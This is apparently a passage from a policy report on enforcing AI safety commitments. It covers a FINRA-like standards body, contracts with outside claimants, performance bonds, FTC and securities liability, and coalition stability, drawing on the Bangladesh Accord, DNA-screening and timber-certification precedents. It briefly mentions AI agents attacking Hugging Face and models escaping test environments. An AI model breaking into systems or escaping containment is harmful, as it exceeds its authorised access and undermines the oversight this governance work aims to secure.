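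The greatest difference between AI and nuclear power is competition. In the 1980s most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state officials approved, so a utility could help a neighbour run its reactor better without losing customers. AI labs sell to the same customers, and one lab's setback can give another an opportunity, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra did for Anthropic. Brokers also compete hard, but FINRA can enforce its rules without their goodwill.

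A rating from 1 to 5 also matters only if the people who hear it accept how the inspectors reached it. Nuclear engineers could count unplanned shutdowns and broken pumps, and a chief executive with a bad score could see which numbers to improve. Frontier labs still disagree about how to show that a model is safe. SAFA could start with the few things it can count, such as missed waiting periods.

The American government has shown that it can stop a frontier model. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that in June 2026 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the measures excessive. These measures look a little like the Peach Bottom order, but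 the NRC had inspectors on site, years of written assessments and a procedure for restarting the plant. In AI the government has the drastic penalty at the top of the enforcement pyramid and very little beneath it. It also lacks an arrangement for acting on a private inspector's findings, like the one that made INPO's letter so dangerous to the managers at Philadelphia Electric.

### What FINRA would be without its statute

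SAFA's planners have not said how it would enforce its rules, as Stan notes. If they copy FINRA's structure without a law behind it, SAFA will have only some of FINRA's powers.

| FINRA's power | What a body without a statute would have |
|---|---|
| Nearly every broker must belong | Only the labs that choose to join |
| Expulsion closes a firm's securities business | Expulsion ends access to the body's own services |
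| A bar keeps a person out of the whole industry | Nothing comparable, since a joint refusal to hire would invite an antitrust suit |
| It enforces federal law as well as its own rules | Its own rules only |
| Law and court decisions shield much of its regulatory work from antitrust and damages suits | Ordinary liability to any lab it punishes |
| It can investigate members, hold hearings and impose fines | Much the same, but only over labs that agree and stay |

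The powers to investigate, hear cases and fine are older than the SEC. In *Alpine*, the appeals court stressed that private exchanges used them before Congress was involved. SAFA could therefore write them into its membership rules, but they are weaker when membership is not compulsory. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), another federal appeals court held that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines. Brokers who want to keep working pay because FINRA would otherwise suspend or expel them, but those who have left the industry can often ignore the fines. A lab that could leave SAFA and keep selling its models could often ignore them too.

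Graham Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight. The histories of nuclear power and stockbroking support his argument, though they also suggest that a public regulator does better when a private body works alongside it.

Congress could give an AI body FINRA's powers, but the *Alpine* ruling suggests that a government agency would then have to review any expulsion that would put a lab out of business before the expulsion took effect. Under the Treasury's July 2026 plan, the new body would have reported to the SEC, which has expertise in securities but not in AI. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the labs' safeguards (abstract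 in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). If he is right, Congress would have to fund expert reviewers inside government as well as the private body.

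## Whether contracts and courts can replace a regulator

A standards body without a statute could still use some of the state's power by writing its rules into a contract. Companies would choose the rules, and arbitrators or ordinary courts would enforce them. Clothing companies and trade unions made such an agreement in Bangladesh in 2013, after a disaster that the companies' own inspections had failed to prevent.

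### The Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza, a nine-storey building housing five garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,138 workers and injuring more than 2,000. Nearly all the Western companies that bought from those factories already had safety standards for their suppliers and used their own staff or paid auditors to check compliance, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020).

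Forty brands and retailers soon signed a five-year agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 companies had signed it, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

The contract, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), set up a steering committee of three company members and three union members, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for a company, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing. The inspector had two weeks to send each report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six weeks to publish it.

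The brands then had to make the factory carry out repairs by fixed deadlines. If a factory refused, they had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

A factory owner who expects an inspection to bring only bills and lost orders has good reason to hide a cracked pillar. The contract therefore also required the brands to negotiate prices or other terms that made repairs affordable, and to maintain their orders from their main suppliers for two years where this was commercially viable. Each brand also paid up to $500,000 a year towards the programme.

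By May 2017, factories had fixed, or said they had fixed, 77 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017). The trade publication Just Style reported that the figure had reached 91 per cent by January 2020. It also reported that the figure had risen by only two points in a year and that just 273 factories had finished every repair required by the first inspections.

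The RMG Sustainability Council, a national body of brands, unions and factory owners, took over the inspections in June 2020. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and 156,325 hazards. Inspectors had verified repairs to 81 per cent of the hazards by 30 June. The method of counting has changed since 2020, so this figure does not mean that safety has declined. Factories said they had dealt with 73 per cent of boiler hazards, but inspectors had confirmed only 13 per cent. Regular follow-up visits for boilers began only in June 2025, so many of the unconfirmed repairs may be genuine.

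### The unions' two cases

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI accused two brands of failing to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and failing to negotiate terms that would let the suppliers pay for the repairs. The steering committee investigated but could not agree. In one case, the three company members found that the complaint had no merit and the three union members found that it did, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). A committee of only company members would presumably have dismissed the complaint.

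The unions asked arbitrators to declare the brands in breach, make them set aside money for repairs and award hazard pay to workers. The brands replied that the contract allowed an appeal only after the committee had made a decision, and that a deadlock was not a decision. If the arbitrators had accepted this argument, three company votes could have blocked any claim. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the cases could go ahead.

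Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). Their payments totaled more than $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018). IndustriALL announced that the second brand alone agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories (at most about $13,000 per factory) and $300,000 to a fund for workers.

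The unions therefore won money for repairs without a regulator's help. But the first settlement took 17 months, and the arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the contract. They also kept the brands' names secret, which spared both companies most of the bad publicity. Bringing a case was also expensive. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) records that each side had to deposit €75,000 per case towards the arbitrators' costs, on top of paying its own lawyers.

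The unions could bring these cases because they had signed the contract. Unlike the brands, they also had a reason to, because they represented people who might die in an unsafe factory and did not have to fear that a strict precedent would later be used against them. The contract made any award enforceable in the courts of the brand's home country, so a brand could not escape one by leaving Bangladesh.

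### The rival Alliance

Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American retailers stayed out of the union agreement and founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. One worry was that, after another disaster, the agreement might expose them to large judgments in American courts, where class actions are easier to bring than in Europe. The Alliance also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. But no union was a party to it, so unions could not take members to arbitration.

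When the Alliance closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs. The Bangladesh Accord's figure at about the same time was 89 per cent. The repair rates are therefore no evidence that the Accord's binding arbitration made factories safer.

The comparison is imperfect because the Alliance covered fewer than half as many factories as the Accord, and each programme measured its own progress. Many factories also supplied members of both, so the Accord's deadlines may have produced some of the Alliance's repairs. But the most likely reason for the similar results is that both groups of buyers could take away a factory's orders. The brands were policing their suppliers, who made most of the repairs, whereas AI labs would have to accept the same pressure on themselves.

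The union agreement has lasted longer. Brands and unions have renewed it several times, and its successor had 300 company signatories by September 2026.

### An AI contract with an outside claimant

Only company leaders and Trump signed the White House Accord, so nobody who might be harmed by a breach has any rights under it. Labs could give such rights to a nonprofit, an employees' union or companies that a rogue agent might attack, such as Hugging Face. A nonprofit with its own endowment would probably come closest to the role of the Bangladesh unions. But it would need enough money to fight a lab in court for years, and it would have no members to hold it accountable.

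A nonprofit trying to enforce a safety contract against a lab would do better in arbitration than in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in federal court must have suffered concrete harm, and a nonprofit suffers none when a lab skips a test. Arbitrators can hear any dispute that the parties agreed in their contract to arbitrate.

The contract would also need firmer language than the White House Accord. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments objects to the accord's statement that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls. Government lawyers would strike both words because nobody could prove a breach. The negotiator would use "will" or "shall", which the accord uses only for a promise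 to hold regular meetings.

| Possible clause | Evidence of a breach | Possible order |
|---|---|---|
| The lab will admit a named evaluator within five days of a request | The request and the access records | Immediate access, plus a fixed sum for each day of delay |
| The lab will report any escape from a test environment within 48 hours | Incident logs and the date of the report | Full disclosure and loss of a deposit |
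| The lab will finish listed tests before using a model internally | Test records and usage logs | No further internal use until the tests are complete |
| The lab will keep its models aligned | No agreed measure | None that an arbitrator could define precisely |

The third clause would carry the most antitrust risk if the labs imposed it on one another. The first two are a better place to start, as long as evaluators can see the logs.

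Ordinary damages would be a poor remedy because they compensate the claimant for its loss, and a nonprofit loses nothing when a lab reports an incident late. An order to admit the evaluator or run the test would be more useful if it came quickly. The Bangladesh arbitrators took 14 months just to decide that they could hear the first case. But the International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration rules normally require an emergency arbitrator to rule within 15 days of receiving the file. An AI contract could adopt a similar procedure and require the arbitrators to publish their rulings and name the labs involved.

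### A performance bond

A lab could also deposit money in advance and lose it if an arbitrator found a breach. Suppose that cheating would gain it $2 billion and that inspectors have a 0.25 chance of catching it. If detection always leads to an adverse ruling, the deposit *F* deters cheating when

0.25 × *F* ≥ $2 billion,

so *F* must be at least $8 billion. If arbitrators would rule against a guilty lab only 80 per cent of the time, the deposit must rise to $10 billion. Doubling the chance of detection would halve either figure, so better access for evaluators could save labs a good deal of money.

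To stop a lab from escaping this penalty by resigning, the contract could hold the money for two years after the lab leaves, while inspectors finish looking for earlier breaches.

Even an honest lab would lose $640 million a year on an $8 billion deposit if the money earned 4 per cent in government bonds instead of 12 per cent in the lab's own business. A 1 per cent annual chance of losing the deposit through a mistaken ruling would add an expected $80 million a year. Anthropic could afford this after its share sale, but a small developer could not, so the size of each lab's deposit should depend on how much that lab could gain by cheating.

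An independent bank or trustee should hold the deposits. If rival labs or claimants could keep forfeited deposits, they would have an incentive to make false accusations. The contract could instead require that the money cover the claimant's legal costs and that the rest go to victims or safety research.

American courts might refuse to enforce such a large forfeit. They generally allow a contract to fix damages in advance only if the sum is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss, and they strike down sums meant to punish. Calling the money a bond would not help, because courts apply much the same rule to bonds. The $8 billion figure is especially vulnerable because it is based on the lab's gain rather than anyone else's loss.

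The labs could try to justify the sum by estimating the public's loss. If a breach raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $10 billion. But a court might ask what the claimant itself had lost, and nobody can confidently estimate how much a breach would raise the chance of disaster.

English law is more promising. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum due on breach was out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Preventing a catastrophe is plainly such an interest, particularly for a nonprofit that exists for that purpose. Labs could choose English law and arbitration in London, although an American court might still resist enforcing the award.

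Directors could probably agree to a bond. American courts usually defer to informed directors who act in good faith and have no personal stake in a decision, and a board could reasonably conclude that a credible promise would win customers or prevent a ruinous accident. Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom than most companies because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Even so, the law firm Holland & Knight lists directors' duties among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. A board's decision would be harder to defend if it gave outsiders lasting control over the company's main product.

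With the bond, the board could still choose to break the rule and pay, which makes the bond easier to approve but limits its effect. A lab that expected a new model to bring in $50 billion might treat $8 billion as the price of releasing it early.

### Promises to the public

A company can also face legal consequences for a public promise, even without a contract. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to that consumer's decision, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026). *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), from the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC could enforce the labs' promises to the Biden administration on this basis.

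Suppose a signatory of the White House Accord never hires an outside auditor. The accord's use of "should" would help the signatory's defence, but the closing line about commitment would not. Zuckerberg wrote the day after the accord that every major American lab had committed to the audits, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A hospital choosing an AI agent might well care about audits, but a student using a chatbot probably would not.

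On 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency opened the inquiry that summer. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person familiar with the inquiry, who said the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July.

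In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing material and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A day earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. When the FTC's investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

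If the FTC does find deception, it usually orders the company not to deceive people again. In August 2026 it finalised orders against three marketing firms that had falsely claimed to target advertisements by listening to conversations through people's devices (FTC, 2026). The firms paid a combined $930,000 and accepted 20 years of monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026). Each later violation could cost up to $53,088, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026). At one violation a day, a year of penalties would come to about $19 million, or about 1% of a $2 billion gain from cheating.

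A second offence can be much more expensive if the FTC counts violations by the number of people affected. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. But seven years is a long time in AI, and an order may not last. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

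### Promises to investors

Securities law lets investors sue over false statements that matter to a share's value. If Anthropic's registration document for its first public offering contained a materially false account of its safety controls, buyers of the shares could generally recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. For later statements, they would have to prove intent or recklessness.

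The Securities and Exchange Commission can also act against companies that mislead investors. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after a fatal crash. A lab that falsely told investors it had tested a model would run a similar risk. But courts often dismiss suits over general claims, such as a commitment to safety, because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

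Investors also can't recover damages unless they have lost money. If a lab secretly skipped a safety test and its share price rose because the model came out early, shareholders would have no loss to claim, even if the model had put the public at risk.

Both kinds of law punish a company for saying something false, so its lawyers can reduce its legal risk by having it promise less, much as lawyers kept some Canadian chemical companies from signing their association's first statement. A lab can also withdraw a promise it made alone, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. The clothing brands, by contrast, needed the unions' agreement to change their promises.

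## Whether enough companies will join and stay

A contract like the one in Bangladesh can bind only the companies that sign it. If every member of an AI agreement holds back a dangerous kind of model but one outsider releases it, the public still faces the danger. Economists have studied this problem for decades in environmental treaties, where a country that stays out still benefits from the cleaner air.

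### Why a valuable agreement loses members

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties no third party can enforce achieve very little when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that stable agreements tend to include fewer parties when the parties would gain more from full cooperation.

One of Barrett's examples has five players, which could be AI labs as well as countries. Each lab that follows a safety rule loses 4 and makes each of the five labs, itself included, better off by 3.

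| Labs following the rule | Payoff to each follower | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

The five labs do best together when all of them follow the rule, getting 11 each for a total of 55. But a lab that leaves gets 12, because the other four still prefer following the rule (8 each) to dropping it (0). A second lab then leaves to get 9 instead of 8, and a third leaves to get 6 instead of 5. The remaining two stay because if either left, the other would be following the rule at a loss and would drop it too, so the lab that left would get 0 instead of 2. The stable agreement therefore has two members, and the five labs get a total of 22.

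Now suppose the rule is worth only 0.9 to each lab for every lab that follows it. With all five in, each gets 0.5. If one left, the remaining four would each lose 0.4 by continuing to follow the rule, so they would abandon it and the leaver would gain nothing. All five therefore stay, but their total gain is 2.5. A more valuable rule loses members because the remaining labs still benefit from following it after one leaves.

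Barrett assumed that members always keep their promises, so even perfect inspectors would not solve the problem of getting enough companies to join and stay. He also argued that an agreement that can stop members from leaving can stop them from cheating, because cheating harms the other members no more than leaving does. That holds only if everyone can see the cheating, which AI labs currently can't.

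The model has other limits. It assumes identical players, but labs differ, and a leading lab might find a rule worth following even if no others did. Barrett warned against applying the results to companies, which can sign contracts that courts will enforce where cooperation is legal. Such contracts still can't make a lab join. Other economists have found that, under some assumptions about costs, large coalitions can survive even when the gains from cooperation are large.

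In the example, a lab that leaves a group of three or more gains 1, so a benefit only members receive, worth slightly more than 1, would keep all five labs in, even though following the rule lowers each lab's payoff by 4. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, used trade sanctions against non-members for the same purpose. Barrett notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such mechanism.

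### Waiting for enough signatures

A lab may be willing to join but unwilling to go first. Treaty negotiators address this with a minimum participation clause, which means the agreement binds nobody until enough parties have signed. If the clause in the example required all five labs, each would choose between 11 and 0, and signing early would carry no risk.

In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model countries that choose the minimum participation threshold themselves. They find that the countries will agree to a binding threshold even though some of them then stay out of the treaty. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) observes that almost every environmental treaty has a minimum participation clause, yet researchers know little about how well these clauses work.

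The signatories may not stick to the clause. If four labs have signed and the fifth refuses, the four can drop the clause and get 8 each instead of nothing. The fifth lab can predict this and refuse to sign so that it gets 12. Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum, which suggests that such clauses mainly reassure countries that were already willing to join.

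Some AI labs may need only the assurance that their rivals will slow down too. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown within hours. Their endorsements did not bind them to anything. An agreement that took effect only once enough companies had signed would have let them commit without slowing down before their rivals, though antitrust law would be an obstacle. The threshold could not be a simple count of companies, since twenty small developers could not make up for one missing leader. It could name the leading labs, or require signatories that together run, say, 80 per cent of the computing power used to train frontier models.

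### What membership could offer a lab

SAFA, the planned standards body, could offer labs a trusted certificate. A certificate is worth little by itself, and one that is easy to get attracts poor performers, as the chemical industry found. Certificates become valuable when large customers require them, as Ford and General Motors did with environmental certificates. The evidence that companies join to win sales is stronger than the evidence for any other benefit of membership. An AI body could therefore gain more by persuading a few big customers to require its certificate than by advertising it to the public.

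Members can share information about threats with one another and keep it from outsiders, which is a benefit of joining. In March 2025, the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attacks on them and worrying new abilities. xAI still stayed out, so this benefit was apparently not enough to attract every leading lab.

Companies readily join such arrangements when membership requires little of them. The Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance proposed a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and near misses. It would analyse the reports, warn affected companies and identify recurring failures. Anthropic, OpenAI and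 Google had not joined, although the alliance began only six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

Hassabis wanted industry to pay for most of his proposed body, partly so that it could afford the computing power for large-scale testing, The Straits Times reports. Shared test facilities would help small developers most, because the leading labs already have their own computers and testers. Anthropic's conduct suggests that outside expertise alone won't keep such a lab in a voluntary scheme. For about two years most major labs had let Britain's AI Security Institute test their new models, but in September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The law firm calls this a first for a major model.

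The same lab was meanwhile negotiating a legally binding deal with OpenAI to stress-test each other's commercial models, with both promising not to keep the other's data. Two companies can negotiate such a deal directly, and each would lose the other's help if it pulled out. In Barrett's model, too, a pair can always sustain cooperation. But testing models already on sale is a smaller commitment than delaying a new one.

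Recruitment is a weaker reason to join than it first appears. Amodei's evidence concerns candidates who prefer one lab to another because of its safety practices. If every leading lab belonged to SAFA, membership would not help a candidate choose between them, though being the only one outside might still hurt a lab. Even a lab known for caution can lose staff who think the whole industry is reckless. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

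Finally, members can influence the rules. SAFA would decide which models need assessment, and a developer outside it could be subject to a benchmark written by competitors. But every vote the founders give a newcomer reduces their own control. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has said that the dispute is over who writes the guardrails and who gets to participate. In November, two months after he likened the dominant American labs to a cartel, Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. That is consistent with Cohere being willing to join if it has equal standing, but BetaKit notes that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the Paris commitments, so Cohere gave up little by signing.

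### DNA suppliers that ask for regulation

Makers of synthetic DNA have run a voluntary safety agreement since 2009. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium check customers and the DNA sequences they order, so that nobody can easily buy the makings of a dangerous pathogen. The consortium has said that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. This is its own estimate, but it suggests that a private body can persuade most of an industry to accept a rule that costs them money.

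In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack explains that screening DNA orders takes money, delays some orders and sometimes makes a company turn a customer away. A supplier that skips screening may win the sale, which gives companies a reason not to join a screening agreement or stay in it. Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA maker that screens its orders, so he would benefit if competitors had to do the same. But he is also admitting a weakness in his own industry's agreement, which he calls "largely an honor system".

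A high market share also gives less protection here than it would in most industries. If 80 per cent of restaurants are clean, most diners are safe, but someone who wants dangerous DNA needs only one careless supplier and has every reason to look for one. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio therefore counts suppliers instead of capacity. By 2030, it wants more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds that companies should disclose little enough that a bad actor can't easily tell which ones would let an order through. This is a problem for any private body that punishes companies through publicity, because naming a careless supplier also shows bad actors where to order.

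The US government has now put its own purchasing power behind screening. Under a policy issued on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Violators can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. That should give suppliers to universities a strong reason to screen. Those that sell only to private customers still have little reason to bear the cost, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

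Major American DNA companies have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks such a law could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would want to keep selling to Americans. The industry's consortium lasted for years without a law to compel anyone, but its members complain about the companies that never joined.

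### Two labels for wood

Timber companies, unlike DNA suppliers, could join an easier programme. Environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. It splits its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members, so timber companies can't outvote everyone else. A year later, the main American forest industry association approved its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. In 1999 European forest owners founded another label, now called PEFC, which later recognised the American programme.

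At first the American industry programme had companies report their own compliance. It began to offer outside audits in 1998, but they were optional. After environmental campaigners protested at its stores, Home Depot announced in 1999 that it would give preference to certified wood, and other chains followed. Campaigners also published side-by-side comparisons that showed where the industry's rules were weaker. The industry programme gave outsiders a role in setting its standard and became fully independent of the trade association in 2007. The sociologist Christine Overdevest concluded in 2010 that the comparisons had pushed the industry to raise its standards.

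The FSC also loosened its labeling rules. Big retailers needed more certified wood than it could supply, so it allowed a version of its label on products that contained some uncertified wood. LEED, the main American rating system for green buildings, had long rewarded only FSC wood, but in 2016 it created a way for wood with rival labels to earn credit.

Competition therefore raised the weaker standard and loosened the stricter one a little. The easier standard still spread further. By the mid-2020s, PEFC and the programmes it recognises covered nearly 300 million hectares, against about 160 million for the FSC, with some forests certified under both. Stricter rules may also have done little to protect forests. A 2018 study of Mexican forests found no measurable effect of FSC certification on deforestation.

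The AI industry could develop rival labels in the same way. The Open Secure AI Alliance works on security and so far doesn't certify anyone, but it already has far more members than SAFA has founders, and a lab that disliked SAFA's tests could ask it for a certificate with easier ones. Whether this would lower standards depends largely on buyers. A hospital that accepted any AI safety label would encourage labs to choose the one that was easiest to earn, but if it read a good comparison of the two, the weaker body would have a reason to improve.

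### The companies most likely to stay out

Meta objects to coordinating with its rivals, though it accepts some outside checks. Zuckerberg says competition and legal liability already give each lab enough reason to be careful, and he cites Meta's delay of its Muse agent for several months. He also says Meta uses independent evaluators in several areas and that "other labs can just do this too". His point about liability has some support, because Meta had recently agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits over children's use of its social networks. But a lawsuit requires that someone has been harmed, and Meta delayed Muse voluntarily.

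Meta has joined groups that don't restrict when it releases models, including the Frontier Model Forum and, in February 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), which writes security guidance and also includes Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It did not sign the Paris call. Its own safety framework would also make a pacing agreement awkward. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta promises to stop developing a model only if that model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the promise no longer applies once another company has released something similar. Meta could stay outside SAFA's first round of evaluations without having to refuse to take part, although 李 reports that its models might come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

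Nvidia has even less to gain from a slowdown, since it sells the chips. Jensen Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He has also said that a lab unable to contain its experiments should shut down, Fladgate reports. Nvidia helped draft the alliance's proposal for reporting incidents. It would probably support rules that make AI safer to buy and oppose any that reduce the number of chips labs need.

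Companies that develop or host openly released models have mixed incentives to join. Mistral signed the Paris call. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts many such models, the company helped draft the incident-reporting proposal. These companies have reason to want better security, but less reason to join a body whose rules assume that a developer can monitor or withdraw a model after release.

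Chinese developers have signed safety commitments but been slow to act on them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. An American body has little to offer a company that sells mainly in China, and American labs may not want to share some of its benefits, such as early warning of security flaws, with a Chinese competitor. Amodei's own plan leaves this problem to coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

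### Which rules need everyone

How much these absences matter depends on the rule.

| Rule | What happens if some capable labs stay out |
|---|---|
| Share reports of incidents | Members still learn from one another, and outsiders miss the reports |
| Protect model weights from theft | Members' models are safer, but a thief can try an outsider |
| Test models before release | Members' customers are safer, but an outsider can release an untested model |
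| Withhold a dangerous ability | The rule fails once any lab releases a model with that ability |
| Limit the pace of development | Outsiders catch up with members or pull further ahead |

Incident sharing largely avoids Barrett's problem, because a lab has to join to get most of the benefit. If ten labs each report two incidents a year, every member receives 18 reports from the others. An eleventh lab would receive 20, but only if it joined. A member could still read the others' reports while hiding its own incidents, so the body would have to suspend access for any member it caught doing this.

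Security and testing come somewhere in between. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a company benefits when competitors improve their security but would rather not pay to improve its own, and that one company's precautions achieve little if others deploy systems that criminals can exploit. Members still benefit from their own spending, though, because it better protects their customers and secrets.

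A pacing agreement gives outsiders the most to gain. Suppose the members are six months ahead of the best outsider and agree to develop at half speed. If the outsider continues at full speed, it gains half a month on them every month and catches up after a year. If the members slowed by only a fifth, their lead would last two and a half years. In general, a lead of *M* months lasts *M*/*s* months if the members cut their speed by a fraction *s*. The leading labs could therefore slow down for a while even if Meta and the Chinese companies did not join, and a year of extra safety research may be worth having. A lab with no lead would refuse, because it would fall behind outsiders immediately.

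OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A company that did this would leave the race, so no other company would have to keep up with it. But Felstead notes that the charter doesn't fix when the promise applies and gives only an example of a possible trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead adds that the arrangement might itself count as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

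Members of a pacing agreement would also become more tempted to leave as their lead over the outsider shrank. They could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start how small the lead may get before the limit ends, and by having a common evaluator measure it. Otherwise each lab would judge the lead for itself, and the first to decide it was too small would end the agreement for the rest.
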